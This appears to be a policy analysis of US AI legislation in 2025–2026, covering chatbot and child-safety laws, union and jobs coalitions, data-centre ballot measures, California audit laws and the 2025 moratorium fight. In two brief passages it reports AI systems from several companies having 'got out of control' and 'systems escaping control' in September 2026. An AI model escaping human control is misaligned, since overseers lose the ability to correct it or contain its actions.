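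Chatbot rules have spread much faster than frontier AI laws. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed such laws by June, and a later count in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that 12 states had enacted rules on companion chatbots in 2026 alone. Only three states have frontier laws, or four counting Connecticut, whose law seems to place lighter duties on developers.

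The gap overstates the power of child-safety arguments, because Trump's order discouraged other kinds of state AI law but made an exception for children. Most chatbot bills also failed. On Public Citizen's list of 20 May 2026, eight had become law and 38 had died. Public Citizen classed six of the eight laws as protecting people from extreme harms, such as encouragement of suicide, and only two as restricting some or all of the manipulative features that keep children attached to a chatbot.

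### Does a chatbot law take the place of a frontier law?

California and New York each enacted both kinds of law within a year, so one does not rule out the other. With separate bills, an opponent has to defeat two instead of one, and parents' groups don't have to defend a definition of catastrophe. But a legislator can also vote for the easy bill and ignore the hard one. Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act and the Energy Department testing bill, but earlier in 2026 Reason listed 12 co-sponsors for the first and only Blumenthal for the second. The testing bill is much stricter, which explains part of the difference, but few of the senators whom the parents persuaded seem to have joined Hawley and Blumenthal on advanced AI.

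Companies can also offer a weak chatbot law of their own. Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI chatbots, and Montoya asked Colorado legislators for a law to protect children. NPR reported that a sponsor promised to consult her but introduced the bill without doing so. It also reported that a person who knew about the drafting said Google had worked on the bill with a health non-profit. The law exempts 12 categories of chatbot. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, thinks the makers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could all claim an exemption. The sponsor, Sean Camacho, replied that the law was meant to stop chatbots from forming intimate relationships with children, and had to allow ordinary commercial uses.

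Even the GUARD Act avoids regulating frontier AI. The committee added a clause that bars the Attorney General from using the act to regulate the development or general operation of AI beyond the act's own provisions. This prevents advocates from later stretching the law to cover dangerous models.

Brad Carson expects child safety and advanced AI to come up together again in a federal bill. In September 2026 he told the Hindustan Times that supporters who want a bipartisan deal may have to compromise on whether it covers only existential risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots. It is odd that children's use of chatbots would be open to compromise, since the issue won 22 votes to none in committee. The difficulty is probably that a federal rule on chatbots could override a dozen state laws, and that liability divides the parties. Carson's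 remark leaves open who would have to give way. An advocate who cares mainly about catastrophe might trade the children's provisions for stronger rules on frontier developers, and would then have to explain the trade to parents who had testified.

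## What do arguments about jobs and creative work add, and which allies do they bring?

Parents who testify about a child's death can move a committee, but few of them have a large organisation behind them. Unions are large organisations, and they can offer a legislator more than a good brief from a think tank. They have members who vote in her district, staff who talk to those members all year, money for campaigns and an endorsement that her opponent would also like.

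The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has nearly 15 million members in its affiliated unions. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and warehouse workers, have about 1.3 million members and unusually good relations with Republicans. Their president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the Republican convention in July 2024, and the union did not endorse a presidential candidate that year. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcasters, has only 160,000 members, but some of them are famous.

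### Unions and frontier bills

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models liable for disasters they caused without taking proper precautions. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while the bill was before the legislature, but on 9 September 2024 it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging him to sign it. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), the letter described the bill's protections against cyber-attacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union explained its interest by saying that people had already stolen members' likenesses and put their faces into deepfake pornography, and it called the bill "a measured first step".

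By this account, the union did not claim that SB 1047 would save jobs, and the bill would not have done so. Safety groups won the union's support without presenting the bill as a labour bill.

Other unions joined, including the Service Employees, with nearly two million members, and California's labour federation. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Mark Ruffalo and other Hollywood figures signed a separate letter accusing the bill's "billionaire opponents" of dismissing real dangers as fantasy. The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office that month, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Earlier in September he had gone to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills closer to its members' interests. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and the other protects the voices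 and likenesses of dead performers.

Labour groups came back the next year to support SB 53, the transparency bill that became California's frontier law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists them as supporters alongside safety groups and Anthropic. Unions also gained from the bill, which set up a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster and reserved three seats for unions whose members AI affects. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had introduced a bill that March on copyrighted works in AI training, with SAG-AFTRA (2025) as a sponsor. Unions bring connections like this to a coalition, although nothing shows that this one affected SB 53.

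It is hard to say how much labour's support contributed to the law, because other changes could also explain why Newsom signed it. The sponsors had dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to answer their opponents, and this time a frontier developer supported the bill from the start of the final debate.

Unions had a clearer common cause with safety groups in the fight over the 2025 moratorium, which threatened state labour rules as well as state AI safety laws. CalMatters reported that the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all opposed it. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said pressure from such groups was the key to its defeat. Winters also opposed the moratorium, so he may be overstating his allies' influence. But some of the Republicans who broke with their party did argue that the moratorium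 would endanger jobs, and they also raised concerns about deepfakes and states' rights.

### Voices, likenesses and training data

Creative workers complain that when AI copies a singer's voice or learns from a novelist's books, somebody else gets paid. Actors took this complaint to the studios before legislators, and their 2023 strike ended with a contract that requires consent and payment for digital replicas.

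Tennessee was the first state to legislate against AI imitations of voices. Its ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security, passed both chambers without a vote against it. The Republican governor, Bill Lee, signed it in a Nashville music bar in March 2024, and it took effect that July. Tennessee had protected people's names and likenesses since 1984, and the new law added voices, including simulated ones. An artist, or a record company that holds an exclusive contract with her, can sue someone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy of her voice. She can also sue the maker of a tool whose main purpose is to produce such copies.

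The music industry employs many people in Tennessee, and the act treats a voice as property, which conservatives are used to protecting. The same worry led to an exemption for likeness laws in the 2025 moratorium deal. The words "main purpose" limit the act's value to safety groups, because a general model that can imitate a singer among many other things probably falls outside that part of it. Two years after the act, a Tennessee bill on catastrophic risk passed one chamber and then failed.

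The federal counterpart is the NO FAKES Act, which would let people act against unauthorised replicas and make platforms liable for hosting them. Reason reported in early 2026 that the bill had 11 co-sponsors, six of them Republicans, and thought it had a real chance. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, goes much further. It would forbid companies to train AI on copyrighted works without the owner's permission, even works they had bought legally, and would let owners sue. It would also cover personal data. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law.

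A month earlier, a federal judge had ruled that Anthropic did not break copyright law by training a model on books it had bought. Reason suggests the bill may be a response to that ruling and argues that it would cripple AI developers, who depend on copyrighted material. Anthropic supported SB 53 and funds Public First, so a safety group that backed the copyright bill to please writers would be supporting a law that could seriously damage its best ally in the industry.

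### Counting the jobs

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026), from the AI policy research centre GovAI, found six federal bills about AI and work in the year to mid-March 2026. Nearly all of them would collect statistics or pay for training.

The best-known bill on AI and jobs is Hawley's with the Democrat Mark Warner. When they announced it in November 2025, Hawley said that experts expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20 per cent within five years, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require every listed company and federal agency to tell the Labor Department each quarter how many people it had laid off, hired or started retraining in the United States for reasons "substantially due"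 to AI, and how many vacant posts it had decided not to fill. The department would publish the totals and decide which private companies must also report. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report and does not limit layoffs.

Other senators have proposed gentler versions.

| Bill | Sponsors | What employers would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (R), Warner and Kaine (D) | Report AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining every quarter | Sent to committee November 2025; House version June 2026 |
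| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks, Husted and Marshall (R), Hickenlooper and Hassan (D) | Share data on AI use voluntarily; disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Introduced December 2025; discussed at a Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Warner (D), Budd (R) | Share anonymised data on AI use, if they wish | Introduced 2026 |

None of these bills has become law, and all will lapse in January when the current Congress ends. The House version of the first bill, also called the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), was introduced only last June.

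The companies clearly preferred the last bill, which forbids agencies to treat anyone worse for refusing to take part. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all backed it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also supports bills on frontier models, backed it too. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called the bill "an important first step" in the senators' announcement, printed in the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*.

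### What the employment evidence shows

In the same statement, Steinhauser said that more than a hundred thousand Americans had already lost their jobs to AI. Experts made much milder claims to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, testified that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

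The main dispute is about young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI was already affecting entry-level work. Palagashvili replied that the figures for young people in fields exposed to AI look more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative models appeared. Other witnesses worried more about careers than about the total number of jobs. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skills, said that a company that automates the demanding parts of a job may be removing the training its future managers need.

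If Palagashvili is right about hiring, the Hawley–Warner bill would miss much of what is happening, because it counts an unfilled post only if somebody held it in the previous quarter. A firm that used to create fifty junior jobs a year and now creates ten would not have to report the other forty.

The layoff figures would also depend on employers' judgement. A company that lost a big contract in the month it bought new software would have to decide which event led it to lay off clerks, and it might prefer the answer that looked better to investors. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Safety groups should therefore be careful with round numbers like Steinhauser's, because a sceptical senator can ask where they come from.

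### Why worried workers may not call their senator

People in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. For this alliance, that gap matters more than how well messages about jobs score. In the surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in five countries, 57 per cent of respondents worried about AI's effect on jobs. Focus group participants often talked about respect and being replaceable, and layoff figures do little to address the fear that one's work no longer matters.

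Unions are probably the best answer to this problem, because they turn members' separate worries into a joint demand. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and membership is very low in fields such as finance, where AI can already do much of the work.

By 2026 politicians were linking AI to job losses. On 23 October Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported his bill alongside an AP-NORC poll in which nearly 80 per cent of people said that protecting workers was important. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

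These polls are weak evidence that the gap has closed. The people in the 2025 focus groups might have given the same answers, since someone can agree that workers need protection without seeing their own job as a reason to vote or write a letter. The events of September 2026 also involved systems escaping control and did little to make job loss look more political. Voters heard far more about AI from politicians in 2026, so their views have probably moved somewhat, but new focus groups would test this better than another poll.

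### California's law on firing

California's unions wanted rules for employers as well as data. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, by 28 votes to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly. It would have required employers to warn workers at least 30 days before using automated systems in decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, together with retailers and grocers, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as quoted in Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

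The new version, SB 947, is narrower, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, no employer in the state may discipline or dismiss an employee based solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel records, and discard the result if the evidence does not support it. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags a worker for chronic absence. If her file shows that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag against her.

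ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters gave up advance notice and protection for gig workers to get this signature. The law no longer covers hiring or promotion either. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes a companion law, SB 951, that makes the layoff-reporting idea more practical. From January 2027, employers that must already give notice of a mass layoff will have to state whether automation caused it, and which jobs and what type of technology are involved.

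Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, the AFL-CIO's state body, said that Governor Gavin Newsom had shown the country how to "put guardrails on AI at work" (TechRadar, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026).

### What safety groups give up for union support

Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, who authored SB 947, said that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans". A safety campaigner could say the same sentence and mean something different. McNerney wants a person to check decisions to dismiss workers, but an AI company could comply fully with SB 947 in managing its own staff and still lose control of a model. Campaigners who borrow the language of human control from labour bills can expect some legislators to think they have already voted for what the campaigners want.

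Labour rules also bring in more opponents. California's frontier law applies only to developers that train very large models, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule on dismissals covers any employer that uses the software, which is why grocers fought SB 7. A safety group that ties its bill to a labour bill may end up lobbying against thousands of businesses that had no opinion about frontier AI.

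Business-minded Republicans are the most likely to leave the coalition. Reason objected even to the Hawley–Warner reports, arguing that the senators want to make AI's effects on work visible so that government can interfere with private decisions. When that article appeared, Hawley was the bill's only Republican sponsor, while three Republicans backed the milder PREPARE Act and four signed a letter asking federal agencies only to collect better data (reproduced in the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*). The numbers are small, but they suggest that these senators are more willing to support measuring job losses than placing duties on employers.

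Unions may also settle for protections for their own members. SAG-AFTRA got its two replica laws in the month that SB 1047 failed, and actors can win protection from studios by contract, without legislation. Union leaders answer to members who pay dues for better pay and conditions, so they would seem to have little reason to refuse if a governor offered them a workplace law in return for dropping a clause on frontier models.

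Supporters of the alliance reply that each side needs the other's votes. Safety groups have expertise and some money but few members, and unions also lose important fights, as they did over SB 7. The argument has some merit, since labour returned to support SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, although it had already won its replica laws. But safety groups need the alliance more. Unions can probably win a narrow workplace law from a Democratic governor without much help from them, and safety groups have no other source of voters comparable to the unions.

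The two sides need each other most when Congress threatens to override all state AI laws, as it did in 2025. The Senate draft that John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating in September 2026 would have overridden only state laws on some catastrophic risks, so it would probably have left SB 947 alone. A union facing such a bill would have to decide whether to spend its members' money defending California's frontier law when the law it had backed was safe.

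## What does campaigning against Big Tech gain, and what does it cost?

Some campaigners talk less about what AI does than about who controls it. They say that a few very rich companies and investors are making decisions that the public should make, and that the law should take some of that power away.

Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is one of the most prominent politicians campaigning against Big Tech. After the midterms he said the new House majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*. Steve Bannon calls the technology magnates around Trump "broligarchs". The consumer group Public Citizen said in *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* that the 2025 moratorium had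 "Big Tech's money and lobbyists all over it". The Tech Oversight Project made a similar complaint about the exemptions in Colorado's chatbot law, which Google reportedly helped to draft.

### Who decides?

A legislator who hears that AI might kill everyone has to decide whether to believe it, and the experts disagree. Casar and his allies ask her the easier question of whether the companies that profit from a model should be the only ones to judge its safety. She can think the risk is small and still answer no, and that answer leads naturally to outside tests, incident reports or government approval.

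Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar criticized Big Tech when arguing for their ban on superintelligence. In their announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders says that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" can't be allowed to write their own rules. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, quote Casar's complaint that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison works because people can accept it without forecasting anything. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, made the point more mildly when she argued for independent auditors, saying that industry could not "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

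The argument against Big Tech leaves open who should make decisions about AI instead of the companies. Casar wants Congress to set limits and fund regulators to enforce them, while Bannon would rather work through the president, according to Straight Arrow News. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter, organised by Humans First, asking the president to require government approval before companies release the most powerful systems. The Sanders–Casar bill would make a new cabinet department responsible for that approval. Until January 2029 the department would answer to Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. People who distrust both the companies and the president may reasonably wonder what they would gain from either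 proposal.

The message can also sound partisan. In its statement on the moratorium, Public Citizen celebrated a vote in which nearly every Republican senator had voted the way it wanted. It then urged the Senate to fight the rest of "this big ugly budget bill", which most of those Republicans supported.

### Electricity bills and ballot measures

In 2026 the campaign found a local target in data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. They use enormous amounts of electricity, and many people blame them for rising bills. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said that people raised utility bills and data centres "almost every time" he knocked on doors, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

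On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Capital B found that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. Some measures were bans, but many only capped a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days.

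Ohio had the most ballot measures on data centers. Voters there told a reporter they were worried about electricity costs, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects quiet, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Barry Blankenship led the campaign in the town of Trenton, where 80 per cent voted to ban sites above 25 megawatts. He said the result showed that "we can beat big tech". People can vote on a data center near their home, but few know how to challenge a company over the way it trains a model.

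Members of Congress have responded with bills on the same complaints. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, proposed making data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Senator Mark Warner's proposal would make them disclose their energy and water use, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, whose sponsors include the Republican Shelley Moore Capito, would change the rules on federal permits and require the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from data centres' costs. Crowell & Moring reports that the Senate voted 73–25 to advance the bill on 9 November, six days after the election.

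### Does the anger reach frontier models?

Some politicians have connected data centres with the risks of advanced AI. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new Democratic senator-elect, spoke out against data centres and has his own plan to ban superintelligence. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a halt to building data centres.

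Voters' motives are harder to determine. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so someone angry about her electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

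The organisers' aims suggest that the bills matter more. Angela Huffman of Farm Action, who fought a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she objected to how the industry treated local communities, not to AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Conserve Ohio, which helped towns write their measures, is now collecting signatures for a statewide limit on large data centres.

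Companies and politicians can also address these complaints without restricting frontier AI. After the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on openness, local investment and the strain on power and water supplies. The White House's legislative framework already covers electricity costs. If data centres paid for all their own power, that would satisfy a voter angry about her electricity bill, but the developer could still train the same model. Capito's bill might even help the industry build faster, depending on what the Senate does with the permit rules.

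Local limits on data centers could slow AI development directly if enough places adopted them, because training needs computing power. But most projects that already have permission will go ahead, and a company that can't build in one town can try another.

Anger about data centres therefore seems more useful for electing people who may support frontier rules than for getting those rules passed. It can also lose the wider coalition a Republican ally. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) describes how Sherrod Brown won his Ohio Senate seat after calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Husted had co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on children and chatbots and another on AI and jobs. Brown may vote for such bills too, but whoever sponsors them next will need to find another Republican.

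### Attacking companies that support regulation

By 2026 some of the companies under attack were asking for rules. In June Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote an essay saying that regulators should treat frontier models like aeroplanes, with compulsory tests and the power to block a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the essay at length. In September OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. A campaigner who tells a legislator that Big Tech fights every rule is wrong about these two companies, and the companies' lobbyists will have told the legislator about their positions.

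Sanders's office replied that promises are easy to make. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the office listed incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of control, and said that companies that had talked about pausing had taken no "meaningful steps" to do so. This response treats the company that lobbies for safety laws much like its rivals. The approach may still appeal to people who work at AI companies. Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, one of the employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, made clear that he was not speaking for his employer.

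Criticizing companies may not be enough to lose their support. Bauer-Kahan had said her audit bill would protect communities from "unchecked power in the hands of a few companies", according to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, and OpenAI still supported it. The bill required little of OpenAI, which probably made the company more willing to support it.

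Public First would have the most trouble joining a campaign against AI money. Its advocacy arm had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Casar's agenda would also abolish super PACs, including those on Public First's side. A Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, fend off a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Allam's progressive backers saw a group that also wants AI regulated use AI money against their candidate.

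Public First responds that it supports candidates who want more government oversight. It could add that Leading the Future raised $125 million for the other side and would otherwise face little opposition on television. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, lost a congressional primary after Leading the Future's network spent heavily against him. He blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but his later comments offer a way to reconcile the two positions. After the midterms, he warned politicians against allying with "the worst parts of the AI industry", which leaves room for alliances with other parts. Whether a company is an acceptable ally should depend on which bills it supports, though a group that takes the company's money is poorly placed to judge.

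### Do safety rules protect the big companies?

Opponents of regulation also use an anti-Big-Tech argument. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture (industry control of the rules meant to restrain it) at the expense of start-ups. A compliance team and a yearly audit cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue but could ruin a small one, so a leading company might welcome rules that require them. If Sacks is right, campaigners who attack Big Tech are helping those same companies when they ask for rules on frontier AI.

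Anthropic responds that the rules spare small companies. Amodei said that Anthropic had supported the $500 million revenue threshold in California's 2025 law to protect start-ups. SB 315, Illinois's 2026 frontier law, uses the same threshold and requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, while technology trade groups and a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI companies, fought it.

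The companies that would have to pay for the audits supported them. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but a rule that exempts small companies is a poor way to hurt them. Investors could reply that successful start-ups grow, and that legislators may lower the threshold later. Transformer explains the endorsements more simply, saying that the largest companies don't expect compliance to be hard.

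The charge is more convincing when a company helps write a federal law that would override stricter state laws. In September 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said policymakers had asked to see its ideas as a bill. He said any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and come in exchange for a stronger national standard, and that states would keep their laws on children and whistleblowers. He also promised to revise the draft to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the draft fell well short of a strong standard and that Anthropic was too comfortable with a weak compromise. Mowshowitz wants stricter regulation, so Anthropic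 faces suspicion from supporters of regulation as well as opponents.

The campaign against data centres may protect established companies from competition, including some of the Big Tech companies that voters wanted to beat. The National Law Review predicts that existing sites, and planned ones that already have permission and power, will become more valuable because local limits make new ones harder to build. Their owners may be able to charge higher rents.

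### What developers would accept in California

Two California bills show how much a bill's text can matter to developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the disaster-liability bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI supported SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 was originally a very different bill. Private organisations chosen by the state's Attorney General would have certified AI models, and a certified developer could not have been sued for injuries or damage unless it had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards.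 The bill's sponsor, the group Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill because of the immunity. Business groups opposed it too, because they thought its terms were vague and industry would have too little say. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, first reduced the immunity to a presumption that a certified developer had taken care, which a victim could challenge with evidence. By July 2026 the bill no longer included even the presumption, and it would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. At Encode's request, the legislature would have appointed some of the commissioners. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI.

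The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. A state agency will designate independent verification organisations, which must have enough expertise and can't accept fees that depend on the result of an assessment. Working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

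| Bill | Duty on developers | Industry's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safeguards for the most powerful models, with liability for disasters | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 813, first version (2025) | None; certified developers almost immune from lawsuits | Trade groups opposed | Rewritten |
| SB 813, final version (2026) | None; an audit may help in court | OpenAI supported; a software trade group opposed | Enacted |
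| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly audit | OpenAI and Anthropic supported; trade groups opposed | Enacted |

OpenAI's support probably did little to pass SB 813. The company announced its support on the day of the signing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), after the legislature had finished voting on 30 August. The concessions didn't win over the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, which still complained that California was creating its own auditing regime.

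The charge of regulatory capture fits SB 813 better than it fits the frontier laws. The audits are voluntary, but a large company can afford one and use it in its defence, while a start-up facing the same lawsuit may have no audit to show the jury. However, the law also removes an old objection to compulsory audits. Trade groups had argued that there were no accepted standards for AI auditors and hardly any auditors. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several California bills, including the 2025 frontier law, that lost their audit clauses before passing.

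The day after Newsom signed SB 813, he signed a chatbot law that requires independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). On 18 September he ordered officials to set up SB 813's auditing system about a year sooner than planned. His order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The Illinois law suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic would accept compulsory audits in California too, at least if auditors mostly checked whether the companies had followed their own safety plans.

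### Power over AI, or dislike of technology companies?

Many people dislike technology companies for reasons unrelated to frontier AI, and a legislator can respond with a law that doesn't address it. Under Casar's Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, a company could not let software use someone's personal data to decide what to charge or pay that person. He said that Delta Air Lines was already pricing tickets this way, which the airline disputed. The bill may be a good one, but it wouldn't show whether a model can help build a weapon. Neither would the privacy law that California passed in 2026 to make data brokers process deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45.

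Antitrust law could work against safety groups because it is meant to make companies compete harder. In September, several AI executives said they favoured an agreement between rivals to slow down, but antitrust lawyers look closely at agreements of that kind. Splitting a large developer in two might also create two companies that race each other.

The two kinds of law differ in whether they change who may build or release a dangerous model, or who finds out when one goes wrong. Casar's ban on superintelligence would make such a change and his pricing bill would not, even though he can make almost the same speech about billionaires for both. In a closely divided Congress, the pricing bill would probably be much easier to pass.

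## How did progressives and the populist right come to work together, and where do they part?

Greg Casar and Steve Bannon both campaign against technology billionaires, but their camps first worked together on a narrower goal in the summer of 2025, when they helped stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. That did not require them to agree on what should replace the proposal, and they have found it much harder to agree on a law of their own.

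### The moratorium of 2025

Republicans put the moratorium in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill that could pass the Senate by a simple majority, so they did not need Democratic votes. The House text would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Ted Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

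The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote. Opposition to the moratorium grew only afterwards, according to Woolf. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

On 5 June Cruz's committee published a new version that tied the moratorium to money, because Senate rules keep anything unrelated to the budget out of a budget bill. States that regulated AI models could lose their share of $500 million in new federal funds for AI infrastructure, which the committee had added to an existing broadband programme. The link to funding gave senators with no view on AI a reason to worry about the moratorium, and opponents warned, according to Axios, that the programme's full $42 billion was at risk. The committee then specified that it was not, and the Senate's parliamentarian,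 who interprets the rules, let the provision stand, as Reason reported in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Many of the objections came from people Republican senators could not easily ignore. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but not a provision that took away their power to protect citizens. Letters also came from attorneys general of both parties, about 260 state legislators, and a group of parents whose children had died after being harmed online.

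Over the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and the moratorium's loudest critic in their party. The deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five. States could still enforce "generally applicable" laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as these did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cruz had chosen the exemptions to suit Blackburn, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect its musicians. The table shows what other opponents wanted. Its last column is an inference from the wording of the deal.

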